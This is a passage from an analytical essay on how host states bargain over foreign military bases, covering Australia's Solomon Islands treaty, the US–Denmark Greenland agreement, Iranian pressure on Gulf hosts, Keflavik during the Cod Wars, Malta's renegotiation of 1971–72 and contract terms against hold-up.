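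The ban covers all foreign bases, including Australian ones. Australia is paying mainly to keep a rival out, although the 2017 agreement still lets Australian forces come when Solomon Islands asks. Sogavare had already said, without being paid, that he would not host a base. Australia has now bought a written commitment that should bind later governments, along with new limits on infrastructure that could serve as a base without being called one.

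Australia has committed A$670 million in grants and A$70 million in cheap loans over ten years, according to PINA's *Australia commits $740m to Solomon Islands under new treaty* (2026). The total is about US$490 million, or US$49 million a year. The United States pays more than that for Camp Lemonnier, a working base in Djibouti. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, since much of the Australian money is for schools, policing and roads that Australia might have helped to fund anyway, and the loans have to be repaid.

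The total is also A$240 million less than the amount promised in Roach's message, though the two figures may cover different periods or programmes. Article 4 of the treaty obliges Australia to provide budget support and help to set up a sovereign wealth fund, but Solomon Times found no dollar figure in the text. Under Article 10, the governments will set the amounts in a financing plan that they write together.

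Spreading the money over a decade gives Australia something to withhold if a later Solomon Islands government changes course. Russia gave up that advantage at Manas by paying early. The lack of a fixed sum is a risk for Solomon Islands, which has made specific promises in exchange for money that Australia has announced but not written into the treaty.

#### The duty to consult

According to PINA's *Australia, Solomon Islands agree to security consultation clause in new treaty* (2026), Albanese said Solomon Islands had committed to "prior consultation" on critical infrastructure and on security cooperation with countries outside the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body. The Forum includes Australia but not China.

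Sogavare, now leader of the opposition, describes much the same duty in Solomon Times' *Sogavare says Australia treaty contradicts "Friends to All" policy* (2026). He adds that countries such as China, Japan and the United States may help only when Forum members cannot meet a need, an arrangement he calls "Friends to One, Others by Permission".

Neither man describes the clause as requiring Australia's permission. A government that must consult Australia can listen, disagree and go ahead. But this reading relies on politicians' descriptions of the duty, and small differences in the clause's wording could matter a lot. The rule about Forum members may restrict the government more than the duty to consult does. If Australia can always say that it is able to meet a need, China will rarely get a chance to help, so a lot depends on who decides whether the Forum's members can meet that need.

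Sogavare also objects that the treaty has no end date and that both governments must agree on when any termination takes effect. If he is right, Australia could delay a Solomon Islands withdrawal. The pact with China is much easier to leave because it lasts five years and a government can decline to renew it.

### Whether the Chinese pact will lapse

Wale has neither confirmed nor denied reports that he told Beijing the pact will not be renewed when it expires in early 2027. At the signing in Canberra, he said that talks with China were continuing and that a non-disclosure clause, which Sogavare's government accepted in 2022, prevented him from discussing the pact.

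Australian politicians have treated the end of the pact as settled. *Solomons signals strategic shift as Canberra treaty looms* (Sheehy, 2026) reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, welcomed it. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not directly answer a question about it. The date is also uncertain, since the Lowy Institute's *Power, influence and the Australia–Solomon Islands treaty* gives early 2028 rather than 2027.

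The Australian treaty has been signed, but it is not yet in force either. Wale plans to put legislation to parliament in January or February 2027, and the treaty takes effect only after both governments confirm that they have completed their own procedures. In the meantime, Solomon Islands has a signed pact with China.

In PINA's *‘Next level’: Australia inks Solomon Islands treaty* (2026), Oliver Nobetau of the Lowy Institute said Australia must have offered "a massive carrot" to bring about the change. The money surely helped, but the order of events suggests it was not the only cause. Australia had been spending heavily on the Solomon Islands police since 2024, while the Chinese pact stayed in place. The change came after Wale became prime minister, and he was asking for a treaty within three weeks of taking office. Australia's offer may have done more to hold his coalition together and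 make the change last than to change his mind.

It also helped that China had little visible presence to lose. It had no base or garrison in Solomon Islands, and it paid no published rent for Australia to match. Undoing a pact that China had barely used was probably much cheaper than closing a working Chinese port would have been.

### Australia's other Pacific treaties

Australia has made similar deals with several neighbours since 2022. Like the American compacts with three other Pacific states, each deal combines a *payment for exclusion* with other aims. The deals differ in how much control they give Australia.

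Australia obtained rights to veto some of Tuvalu's and Nauru's dealings with third parties, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm. Both are among the smallest countries in the world. Vanuatu resisted because China is its largest external creditor, and its politicians worried for months that an Australian veto would cut off Chinese finance. The treaty text that Australia published in June 2026 gives Australia the right to be consulted about outside involvement in Vanuatu's critical infrastructure, but not to approve it.

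Solomon Islands appears to have got terms closer to Vanuatu's than to those of Tuvalu or Nauru. China had a stronger position in Solomon Islands and Vanuatu before Australia made its offer, which fits the idea that a host with a better outside option concedes less. But four countries are too few to establish the pattern, and Tuvalu and Nauru may have conceded more only because they depend so heavily on Australia.

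In 2024 Australia promised Papua New Guinea A$600 million over a decade, including the cost of a team in Australia's national rugby league competition, as part of a pact linked to security. Solomon Islands is to receive more than that, although Papua New Guinea has more than ten times as many people. This may be because Solomon Islands already had a pact with China that Australia wanted to undo, while in Papua New Guinea Australia was only trying to prevent one.

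Fiji's treaty, the Ocean of Peace Alliance, commits it and Australia to work together on defence, to confer when a security crisis breaks out and to act if there is an armed attack in the Pacific, according to the Fiji Times. It looks more like the mutual defence relationships that Pettyjohn and Kavanagh describe than payment for keeping China away. PMN reported that Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, said the treaty did not threaten relations with China and told Australia that "your enemies are not necessarily my enemies".

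### China's account and the case for free choice

China presents its role as ordinary cooperation between equals. Guo said in November 2026 that China's relations with Pacific countries contained no "geopolitical rivalry or bloc confrontation". After the Fiji treaty, China said it hoped that countries would respect the independence of Pacific nations and avoid harming the interests of others. China also had an understandable reason to want a security role in Honiara, where rioters had attacked ethnic Chinese businesses. Kelly, a harsh critic of the pact, considers that reason legitimate.

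The account is less convincing about the terms in the leaked draft. Protecting Chinese shopkeepers from a riot doesn't require a right to resupply naval vessels or secrecy from Solomon Islands' parliament.

Many Pacific politicians would reject the idea that anybody bought or won their countries. Solomon Islands had every right to sign with China in 2022, as Kelly says, and with Australia in 2026. Wale said his caucus and cabinet had agreed unanimously to the treaty. He got money for a policy his party had campaigned on, as well as more jobs and easier visas for Solomon Islanders in Australia. Nobetau took this as evidence that Australia was listening to what its Pacific partners wanted.

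Sogavare draws the opposite conclusion from the same principle. He argues that an independent country should be a friend to all and should not write into law that one friend comes first. He notes that the restrictions fall mainly on Solomon Islands, while Australia keeps its alliances and its freedom to make new ones. That is a fair description of the bargain, but his own government signed a pact with China and kept the text from the public. If the leaked draft is accurate, that pact let China act "according to its own needs".

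Australia responds that members of the Pacific Islands Forum are responsible for Pacific security. The Forum's 2018 Boe Declaration commits its members to tackle security problems together, and several of them sent personnel to Honiara in 2021. But Australia is by far the richest member, so it will usually be the first choice under a rule that gives priority to Forum members.

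## Threats and pressure on host states

Australia won its treaty with Solomon Islands mainly by offering money. A stronger country can also get its way by making the host worse off if it refuses. This pressure may come from a state that wants a base, or wider rights at one it already has, as the United States did in Greenland in 2025 and 2026. It may also come from an enemy of that state that wants the base closed, as Iran did during the war of 2026.

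### How a threat changes the bargain

In the earlier bargaining example, hosting costs the host 10 a year, the site is worth 100 to the user, and they settle on a price of 55. Suppose the user now threatens to do the host 60 worth of harm if it refuses, and the host thinks there is an even chance that the user means it. Refusing then carries an expected harm of 30, so the host would accept any price above −20, meaning it would host the base even if it had to pay the user up to 20. If the two sides still split the gain equally, the price falls from 55 to 40.

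The host also has to believe that agreeing will spare it the harm. If it expects the user to be just as likely to hurt it afterwards, agreeing makes it no safer, and the price stays at 55. In general, the lowest price the host will accept is *c* − (*q* − *r*)*t*, where *c* is its cost of hosting, *t* is the threatened harm, *q* is the chance of suffering that harm after refusing, and *r* is the chance after agreeing. A government known for breaking its word may make threats that are believed but still don't work, because *r* is as high as *q*.

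Many threats, if carried out, would also hurt the country that makes them. If a tariff would cost the host 60 and the user 20, the price in the example falls only to 45. If it would cost each country 60, the threat doesn't lower the price.

A government that expects the host to give in quickly is tempted to use threats, because it would have to pay if the host accepted an offer of money. A threat does the most harm to the government making it when the host refuses, since that government must then carry out the threat or back down.

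An enemy of the state using the base can threaten to harm the host if the base stays. In the model, this threat has the same effect as a rival's payment to keep that state out, because closing the base would spare the host the expected harm. Russia may have tried both methods on Kyrgyzstan in 2009, when it offered loans and, according to a Kyrgyz official, threatened to expel migrant workers.

### The American campaign for Greenland

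Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark with about 57,000 people. It hosts Pituffik Space Base, an American base in the far northwest. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he repeatedly threatened to take control of Greenland, arguing that the United States needed the island for its own security and that Denmark could not protect it.

Denmark responded partly by spending more. In September 2025 it set aside 1.6 billion kroner (about $250 million) for Greenland over four years in an infrastructure agreement, according to The Local's *Denmark to invest billions in Greenland infrastructure* (2025). It put much more into defence. The Danish Ministry of Defence's *Second Agreement on the Arctic and North Atlantic* lists 14.6 billion kroner for a first package of Arctic measures and 27.4 billion for a second. Denmark had its own reasons to strengthen its Arctic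 forces, including Russia, so American pressure can't explain all of the spending. Still, the infrastructure money suggests that a threat from one power can lead a host's existing partner to pay it more.

US pressure on Denmark to cede Greenland peaked in January 2026. The Trump administration refused to rule out military action, and Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries from 1 February unless Denmark ceded the island, according to SpaceWar's *What we know about Trump's Greenland 'framework' deal* (2026). *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that he also suggested he might take the United States out of NATO. On 17 January, Greenlanders held the largest protest in their history in Nuuk, the capital.

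Denmark could not have defeated an American invasion, but it could make one more damaging to the United States. It led a military exercise in Greenland with eleven other countries, including Britain, France and Germany. The official reason was Russian activity. Outside analysts, and later Danish government sources, said the real aim was to station allied soldiers where an invasion would bring the United States into conflict with much of NATO.

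On 21 January, Trump met Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Trump then dropped the tariff threat, ruled out force and announced a "framework" for a deal. ArcticToday's *Trump touts 'total access' Greenland deal* reported that European markets rebounded and Wall Street's main indexes moved back towards record highs. Investors evidently thought the tariffs would hurt American companies too, which would have made the threat costly to carry out.

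Trump described the framework as "total access" with no time limit. Officials wondered how much of it was new. E&E News pointed out in *‘Old wine in a new bottle’* that the 1951 defence agreement between the United States and Denmark already allowed the Pentagon to establish bases in Greenland. As amended in 2004, however, the agreement required the United States to "consult with and inform" Denmark and Greenland before any significant change to its operations or facilities. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026), American negotiators wanted to remove every limit on the US presence.

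Another idea was to make the bases sovereign American territory. Chatham House's *If Trump’s ‘framework’ Greenland agreement relies on creating ‘sovereign’ bases* (2026) warned that this could cause legal trouble for decades because Greenland has a right to independence. Britain had created a similar problem in the Chagos Archipelago.

### What the agreement gives the United States

Trump signed the agreement in New York on 22 September 2026 with the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, and Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen. The text (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*) amends the 1951 agreement rather than replacing it. Its preamble reaffirms the sovereignty and territorial integrity of the Kingdom of Denmark, so Trump got neither the ownership he had demanded nor sovereign bases.

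The United States may modernise and expand Pituffik and set up new *defence areas* (the agreement's term for places where the US runs a military base) at Narsarsuaq in the south and Mestersvig in the east. The three governments still have to agree on the details of both new sites.

Article IV also lets the United States establish new defence areas. The party that wants one must propose its location, size and activities. The parties then discuss the proposal in a standing committee and decide "implementation details based on mutual agreement". If they can't agree within 90 days, the dispute goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

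Article IV provides no further step if the ministers cannot agree. Denmark and Greenland could argue that a new base requires mutual agreement, which would give them more control than the old duty to consult and inform. The United States could answer that it already has the right to a base and that only the details are open. Both sides can claim that the wording supports them, and the question may not be resolved until they disagree about a specific site.

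ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026) reports that American forces also get wide freedom of movement, including undersea access. Countries outside NATO may not set up military installations in Greenland, with or without staff, or keep forces there persistently. Percival (2026), in *Trump secures Greenland military deal*, says this rule allows exceptions if all three governments consent, but the wording ABC News quotes includes no exceptions. The difference matters little in practice because the three governments could amend the agreement by consent.

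Washington also gets a say over sensitive foreign investments, according to Percival. The agreement defines sensitive sectors to include critical infrastructure and resource extraction. The investment terms could affect Greenland more than the military ban. China had no base in Greenland, but Chinese companies might want its minerals, and a government that can't freely accept their offers has less bargaining power with everyone else.

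Article IV requires the United States, as far as possible, to give Greenlandic firms the contracts for building, supplying and maintaining the defence areas, but it sets no rent. Djibouti obtained similar preferential access to contracts at Camp Lemonnier. The value of these contracts to Greenland depends on how much the Americans build and how much of the work local firms can do.

### Duration and an independent Greenland

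The agreement has no end date, and the parties can amend it only by mutual consent. The preamble refers to reinforcing the "permanent nature" of the existing defence arrangements, so the negotiators treated permanence as something the United States already had. By contrast, Djibouti can ask for higher rent when the American lease expires in the 2030s.

Under the agreement, an independent Greenland would remain in NATO and take over Denmark's rights and obligations. Percival reports that Denmark and Greenland must ensure that the new state makes these commitments. Greenland would therefore become independent with the American bases in place and the ban on non-NATO forces still in effect. Independence would normally have given Greenland a chance to bargain again, and it could have asked for rent, shortened the American stay or sought offers from other powers.

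In return, the agreement recognises the Greenlanders as a people with the right to self-determination and notes the procedure for independence in Article 21 of their self-government law. Until then, that procedure had been a matter between Greenland and Denmark. Sara Olsvig, a Greenlandic scholar of Arctic politics, told Petersen (2026), in *Derfor er Grønlands selvbestemmelse med i forsvarsaftalen med USA*, that she understood why Greenland wanted this in the text, and called it a message to Denmark and the United States, and perhaps to the wider world.

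The United States has now signed a document that leaves Greenland's future to its people. This would make annexation harder to defend, though it wouldn't physically stop an American president who wanted to seize the island.

### Two accounts of one agreement

Trump told the UN that the deal gave the United States "permanent control" over Greenland's security. A few days earlier, Denmark and Greenland had insisted they were ceding no sovereignty, according to The Irish Times' *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory's sovereignty* (2026). Nielsen said the deal was "to the benefit of us all", according to Euronews' *US and Denmark reach deal over Greenland's security* (2026).

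"Permanent" fairly describes a deal with no end date, but "control" overstates it, because Denmark keeps sovereignty and the United States needs agreement on the details of new bases. The Danish and Greenlandic account leaves out how much freedom the two governments gave up over investment, other countries' forces and the terms of independence. The three leaders chose words to satisfy different voters, and the new name for the base at Manas had served a similar purpose.

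Greenland's parliament approved the agreement 16 to 0, with seven abstentions, on 3 November, according to Sweden Herald's *Greenland’s Parliament Approves US Defence Agreement, Denmark to Vote on November 19* (2026). The Danish parliament approved it 109 to 0 on 19 November. The agreement takes effect once both parliaments have approved it and the United States has been notified by diplomatic note, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026).

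### What the threats achieved

The United States could probably have got much of this without threats. The 1951 agreement already allowed new bases, and Denmark wanted American forces to help defend the Arctic. The promises about investment and independence are harder to explain without the pressure, since they restrict Greenland well beyond the bases. Trump did not get the island itself, although that was the condition he had attached to the tariffs.

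For Denmark and Greenland, the main benefit of the security pact with the United States was an end to the threats. Frederiksen said the process had not been easy, and Nielsen hoped the vote would bring calm after many Greenlanders had worried about their future. The Danish foreign minister said the deal "removes all uncertainty" over the territory but that trust in the United States needed rebuilding (Bryant, 2026, *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US*). Barsoe and Jeppesen (2026), in *Greenland welcomes US military pact but trust still shaky*, found a similar mixture of relief and distrust in Greenland.

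Their distrust is reasonable because the United States was already Denmark's NATO ally and a party to the 1951 agreement when it threatened to take the island. A new agreement gives Denmark a clearer text to cite, but no outside body can force an American president to respect it. In the model's terms, Denmark and Greenland had to settle without knowing how far *r* had fallen.

Greenland also had protection that most small hosts lack. Denmark spoke for it and funded it, other European countries sent soldiers, and the threatened tariffs would have affected several large economies that could retaliate. A poor state outside any alliance would have had fewer ways to harm US interests in response to the same threats.

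### When an enemy wants the base closed

The 2026 war with Iran put pressure on states that host American forces. Iran struck three of them, Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. It had a military reason to disable American facilities whatever the host government did next, so not every attack should be read as an attempt to coerce the host. But the damage still showed other hosts what Iran might do to them.

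Gulf governments have to weigh whether hosting American bases makes them safer. Suppose a host expects Iranian attacks to cost it 80 a year if it keeps the base and 20 if it doesn't. Its cost of hosting rises from 10 to 70, and the equal-split price rises from 55 to 85. If it instead expects to lose 30 a year with American protection and 90 without it, its cost of hosting falls from 10 to −50, and the price falls from 55 to 25. The same war can therefore make a host demand more money or accept less, depending on whether it thinks the base draws Iranian attacks or protects against them.

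Teraoka, Klingner and colleagues (2026), in *Do the Benefits Outweigh the Risks of Hosting U.S. Military Bases?*, describe how the war has made this calculation less favourable to the United States by raising concern that the bases expose Gulf states to Iranian retaliation without protecting them well enough. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has asked these states to pay for American help protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz. In the model, a host would pay the user only if it valued the protection more than the user valued the site. A government whose territory has just been hit by missiles may be hard to persuade that the protection is worth that much.

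The doubts have spread to hosts far from the Gulf. Teraoka and colleagues report concerns in Japan that Washington did not consult its allies enough before starting a war that exposed them to retaliation, and that it has seemed reluctant to defend partner countries. Japan's possible attackers are different, but it would also be exposed to retaliation if the United States began a war from bases on its soil.

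Britain also came under pressure. It had refused to allow attacks on Iran from Diego Garcia, but American B-1 bombers were at RAF Fairford, an air base in southwest England. In early October 2026 the United States suddenly withdrew them, reportedly in response to an Iranian threat. Iran had put pressure on the user of the base if the Americans acted to protect the aircraft, or on the host if the British government wanted them gone. The bombers left without Iran striking the base, although the United States can still negotiate their return.

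The episode is striking because Pettyjohn and Kavanagh class Britain as an enduring partner, the most dependable kind of host. British elites' attachment to the alliance gives them a reason to keep hosting American forces, but the country is still vulnerable to missiles. But the connection to an Iranian threat rests on reports and is too uncertain to show that such threats work on Britain.

### Why limited strikes frighten hosts

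Pettyjohn and Kavanagh warned in 2016 that an adversary could use military, diplomatic and economic pressure to make hosts close American bases or refuse permission to use them in a crisis. If this pressure worked, the adversary could neutralise most of the US military's capabilities without fighting. They also thought policymakers often overstated the danger. Hosts had approved about nine in ten formal American requests to use their territory for operations, and local opposition to a base often grew without foreign help.

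Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that host states more often refused access outright when the United States planned a limited punitive strike, but tended to allow access with restrictions for major combat operations. They attribute the difference to hosts' greater concern about retaliation after limited strikes.

A likely reason is that a limited strike leaves the enemy government in power, angry and able to retaliate. The United States may consider the matter closed after one night, but the host still has to live near the country it helped attack. In a major war, the United States may destroy much of the enemy's ability to do so, and it will usually have more forces nearby to defend the host.

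A host state can become a target even when an attack is not launched from its territory. When the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their airspace, so aircraft based in England had to fly around them. The bombers had not flown from Italy, but Libya then fired two missiles at a US Coast Guard station on the Italian island of Lampedusa, both of which missed.

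An enemy's threats are frightening but less effective if it seems likely to attack a host state even when the host refuses access. If Libya would attack Italy whether or not Italy helped the Americans, the Italian government could not protect the country by refusing them. An enemy that wants hosts to refuse access has to spare those that do, which may mean leaving useful American facilities alone.

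The finding about limited strikes probably understates how much host states' fear restricts the United States. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh note that the United States may not formally request access when it expects a refusal, so the most frightened hosts may never appear in the record. They also found that governments often revisit their decisions during an operation. A host that has allowed restricted access may later loosen or tighten its restrictions, which gives an enemy a reason to keep threatening it after the operation begins.

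Hosts were more willing to help when they could defend the operation as legitimate to their own public and to other countries, for example because it answered open aggression or had UN Security Council backing. A government that can justify its choice at home may find it easier to withstand an enemy's threats, even though legitimacy doesn't physically protect it from attack.

### Iceland and the Keflavik base

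Iceland, the small host state, was the one making threats during the Cod Wars, its fishing disputes with Britain. It has no army, and in the mid-1970s it had about 220,000 people. American forces had been at Keflavik, in the southwest, since a defence agreement in 1951. They used the base to track Soviet submarines and aircraft moving into the North Atlantic, and few other places were as good for this.

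Fish made up most of Iceland's exports, and British trawlers took a large share of the catch off its coast. Iceland extended its exclusive fishing zone to 12 nautical miles in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. Each time, Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers. In the 1970s Icelandic patrol boats cut the trawlers' nets loose, and ships from the two sides rammed each other.

Iceland couldn't beat the Royal Navy in its fishing dispute with Britain, but Icelandic politicians could threaten to close the base at Keflavik and leave NATO. That would have harmed the United States and the rest of the alliance, so Britain's most important allies had a reason to want the dispute settled. Britain could give up some of its cod catch much more easily than NATO could replace Keflavik.

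Iceland's threat to close the American base was believable partly because many Icelanders wanted the troops out. The coalition that took office in 1971 had promised to revise the defence agreement so that they could leave. But in 1974 about 55,000 people, a quarter of the population, signed a petition to keep them. Closing the base would therefore have hurt the Icelandic government at home as well as its allies abroad.

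Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain in February 1976. In June the two countries reached an agreement that gave Iceland almost everything it wanted. It allowed an average of 24 British trawlers a day inside the 200-mile zone for six months, after which Britain had no right to fish there.

The Keflavik base was only one of the reasons Britain accepted Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit. Many other countries were moving to 200-mile zones, and the European Community, which Britain had joined, adopted its own from 1977. Patrolling was also expensive for Britain, and collisions damaged its frigates. Iceland cared more about the fish than Britain did, so it might have held out even without the base.

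Britain also had little reason to think that one concession would settle the dispute. It had accepted Iceland's 12-mile fishing limit in 1961, only to face a demand for 50 miles later. Soon after the temporary deal it made in 1973 expired, Iceland was enforcing a 200-mile limit. By 1976 Iceland had little left to claim, which may have made the final settlement easier to accept.

The Americans stayed at Keflavik for another thirty years. They chose to leave in 2006, over the Icelandic government's objections.

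## Why hosts reopen deals, and the contract terms meant to stop them

Host governments can reopen base agreements, much as Iceland sought a wider fishing zone about ten years after its 1961 agreement with Britain. A government signs for a fixed term, the foreign power builds runways and barracks, and then the government or its successor asks for more. Economists call this *hold-up*, which means demanding better terms once the other side has made an investment it can't take back.

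### How building a base weakens the builder

The economist Raymond Vernon described the pattern among mining and oil companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company invests, it can choose between countries, so a government that wants a mine has to offer generous terms. Once the mine is producing, the government knows the ore is there and the company can't easily recover its investment, so the government can raise taxes without driving the company away. Vernon called the original deal an *obsolescing bargain* because the company's position weakens as the project succeeds.

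In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson traced the problem to assets that are worth much more in one use than in any other. A buyer may start with a dozen possible suppliers, but once one of them has built a factory to serve that buyer, the two depend on each other. An air force may likewise have several possible hosts before it builds a base but only one afterwards.

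The *amount exposed* to new demands is the value of the installation in place minus what the user could recover by leaving. Suppose a base is worth $300 million to the user over the rest of its life, after the agreed rent and running costs, and the user could recover $50 million by taking its radars and vehicles elsewhere. That leaves $250 million exposed. If the host demands an extra $200 million, the user should pay, because it keeps $100 million by staying and only $50 million by leaving.

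If the host gets nothing from an empty base and the two sides split the $250 million equally, the host gains $125 million. If construction costs $200 million, the user gains $100 million on the original terms but loses $25 million on the new ones. A user that expects the host to demand the new terms won't build, and the host gets neither the base nor the rent. So a host may want terms that are hard to change.

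A foreign military's exposure to new demands from its host depends on how much the base is worth to it now, regardless of what the base cost. By 2014 the United States had little left to lose at Manas, in Kyrgyzstan, because its combat mission in Afghanistan was ending. New construction increases the exposure. The Pentagon's spending on Camp Lemonnier gives Djibouti more to bargain over when the lease ends in the 2030s.

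Firms that fear hold-up can write a detailed contract and sue if the other side breaks it. *Contracting States* (2009), by the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt, explains why this works less well between governments. No court can force them to comply, and nobody can foresee every war, election or technology that will matter in the next fifty years. Their agreements are therefore *incomplete contracts*, which leave many questions open. The user gets the right to use the site, while the host, as sovereign, usually keeps the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't settle. That right becomes more valuable as more unforeseen questions arise.

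Cooley and Spruyt also see a benefit in leaving agreements incomplete. Two governments that could not agree on terms for the next fifty years may still agree on terms for the next five, then bargain again when they know more. Reopening a deal can therefore be part of what both sides agreed to.

### Malta and NATO, 1971–72

Malta became independent from Britain in 1964 and signed two linked agreements, one letting British forces stay and the other providing British aid. Both were due to run until 1974. Dom Mintoff became prime minister on 17 June 1971 and immediately told Britain that the agreements were no longer valid, according to Hansard (1971). He wanted rent instead of aid, and he withdrew NATO's right to use the island.

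By September, Britain and its allies had offered £9.5 million a year, and on 30 September Britain made an interim payment of £4.75 million for the six months to March. Over Christmas, Mintoff demanded more money, as the foreign secretary told Parliament in January (Hansard, 1972). *The Royal Army Medical Corps*, a history of the corps in Malta, puts the new demand at an extra £9.5 million, along with limits on other NATO countries' use of the base. Mintoff set 31 December as the deadline for British troops to leave.

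Britain answered on 29 December by announcing that it would withdraw all 3,500 troops. Mintoff then extended the deadline to 15 January, and later to 31 March. At talks in Rome in February, the allies offered £14 million a year for seven and a half years, plus separate economic aid (Hansard (1972)). The two sides signed on 26 March, five days before the troops had to leave.

Denis Healey, speaking for the opposition, congratulated Mintoff on getting nearly three times the original offer and the British government on not increasing its own share (Hansard (1972)). Both compliments were accurate. Britain would pay £5.25 million a year, the same amount it had offered in September. The whole increase came from the other NATO countries, whose share rose from £4.25 million to £8.75 million, according to *The Royal Army Medical Corps*.

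Malta is an awkward example of hold-up. Britain had airfields and naval facilities on the island that it couldn't take home, but it was prepared to abandon them rather than pay more. Its allies had much less invested there, but they had good reason to worry about who would move in after Britain left. Their extra £4.5 million a year therefore looks more like a payment to keep rivals out than a payment to keep the facilities.

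The CIA memorandum *White House Role in Malta Negotiations* recounts that in the summer of 1971 Mintoff demanded $4.8 million immediately to get through a financial crisis. The State Department accepted the British view that there was no crisis. By the time Britain reluctantly agreed to pay, Libya had already given Mintoff cash for throwing NATO out. The delay probably cost the allies more than $4.8 million, since Mintoff could then bargain without fear of running out of money.

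Mintoff also had a fair case for reopening the deal. Three-quarters of British aid in the first five years had come as loans, so Malta would have to repay part of what it received for the bases. The previous Maltese government had complained in 1967 that Britain was cutting its forces, and the jobs that depended on them, too quickly. The new agreement lasted its full term, and British forces left when it ended in March 1979.

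### Long terms

A long lease takes away the host's regular chance to ask for more. Under a five-year lease, the user has to pay again to keep using its runway each time the lease expires. The 2025 treaty on Diego Garcia avoids this for 99 years (reprinted with its annexes in Bagheri 2025, *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Mauritius concerning the Chagos Archipelago*).

But a long term stops only a host that feels bound by it, and Mintoff dropped agreements that had three years left. A long term can also make the deal look worse every year. The United States leased Guantánamo Bay from Cuba in 1903 for $2,000 a year in gold. Under a 1934 treaty, the lease continues until both governments agree to end it or the Americans leave, and the rent is now about $4,085 a year. Fidel Castro's government cashed one cheque, in 1959, and has refused the money since.

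The Guantánamo lease has survived because American troops hold the land. In 1964 Castro cut off the base's water, the strongest peaceful pressure available to Cuba. It failed because the United States built a desalination plant, and the base no longer depended on Cuba.

Britain and Mauritius tried to protect the value of the agreed payments from inflation. Britain would pay £165 million in each of the first three years and £120 million in each of the next ten. Only after that would the payment rise with British inflation. At 2% inflation, £120 million in the thirteenth year would be worth about £95 million in first-year money, and later increases would start from that reduced value, so Mauritius would have some reason to complain in the 2040s.

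### Notice periods

A notice period prevents a sudden eviction and gives the user time to move its equipment, find another site and try to change the host's mind. The Americans used about four of their six months' notice at Manas in 2009 to negotiate a new agreement.

Mauritius would need at least four or five months to end the Diego Garcia treaty, even with good grounds. Britain would have 30 days to accept or reject the notice. If Britain rejected it, a Joint Commission of the two governments would have three months from its first meeting to find a solution. Britain would then have another 30 days to start arbitration. If Britain did nothing, the treaty would end.

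A withdrawal deadline also helps the host extract money from the user. Each of Mintoff's deadlines forced Britain and its allies to decide what Malta was worth to them, and he lost little by changing the date. Six months is enough time to fly out a squadron but hardly enough to build a port. Longer notice weakens this tactic because the user can finish a replacement before it has to leave.

The host has to enforce the deadline itself, and its ability to do so depends on whether the country using the base is willing to leave. Britain had begun to withdraw from Malta. If American troops stayed on Diego Garcia after Mauritius had lawfully ended the treaty, Mauritius would have no force that could remove them.

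### Payment in instalments

A user that pays everything in advance has nothing left to withhold, as Russia found at Manas. Instalments give the host a reason to keep to the deal in later years. In the worked example, suppose the host would lose future rent worth $60 million if the user left. The two sides would then have $310 million at stake, the $250 million exposed plus the $60 million rent. An equal split gives the host $155 million, but it was already getting $60 million of that. It therefore gains $95 million by reopening the deal, compared with $125 million if it had no future rent to lose.

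If *R* is the value of the rent still to come, the host gains (250 − *R*)/2 by reopening the deal, which falls to zero only when the future rent is worth as much as the exposed investment. Modest instalments therefore reduce hold-up without preventing it. A user that has built something expensive needs to owe the host a lot of future rent to remove the gain from reopening.

Under the Diego Garcia schedule, the annual payment falls by £45 million after three years, when a yearly development grant of the same amount begins. The yearly total stays at £165 million, so Mauritius would never reach a point where it had received most of the money and would lose little by leaving the deal.

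Instalments also expose the host to the user's bad faith. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain kept two military bases there and promised £12 million in aid over five years, with further aid to be reviewed every five years. It paid for the first five years and then stopped. Greek and Turkish Cypriots had been fighting, and Britain argued that it couldn't be sure the money would benefit both communities. Cyprus has long regarded the later payments as overdue, but it can't evict Britain for not making them.

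On paper, Mauritius can end the treaty over non-payment, which is one of its two grounds for termination, but it cannot get a tribunal to order payment. Disputes over the treaty's meaning, including the amounts due, go only to negotiation unless Mauritius tries to end the treaty. Threatening to end it would be far out of proportion to a late payment.

Money that a host expects but hasn't received can also put pressure on it. According to the Institute for Security Studies, the Mauritian government and the International Monetary Fund had counted on the treaty payments to help reduce the country's debt. The absence of those payments has complicated the budget, and Mauritius can't complain too loudly about the money without seeming to care more about revenue than decolonisation.

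### Exclusivity clauses

An exclusivity clause stops the host from also giving a rival power military access, or using the threat of doing so to raise the price. The broadest examples are the compacts of free association between the United States and three Pacific countries it once administered for the United Nations. The compacts with the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia took effect in 1986, and Palau's in 1994. They give the United States responsibility for the three countries' defence and the right to keep other countries' armed forces out. In return, the three countries receive aid, and their citizens can live and work in the United States.

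Congress has to renew the aid every fifteen or twenty years, but the American defence rights don't expire with it. Palau's exclusion of other militaries, for instance, lasts for 50 years from 1994. Legally, the hosts therefore have little to sell at each renewal, but in March 2024 Congress still approved about $6.5 billion for the three countries over 20 years, or roughly $325 million a year for fewer than 200,000 people.

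They still have leverage partly because the clause covers foreign armed forces and leaves commerce largely alone. In February 2024, while the funding was stalled in Congress, Palau's president, Surangel Whipps Jr, wrote to an American senator about two Chinese offers, neither of them for a naval base. He said China would fill every hotel room in the country and pay $20 million a year for land for a "call center". The letter gave Congress a reason to hurry, and Congress passed the funding the next month.

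The Diego Garcia treaty goes further in restricting civilian activity. If Britain still objects to a project on the other Chagos islands after its security review, the matter goes to the Joint Commission. Britain can block the project there because every decision needs both governments' agreement. Bagheri calls this an effective veto. On Diego Garcia itself, Britain only has to notify Mauritius to admit another country's aircraft and ships.

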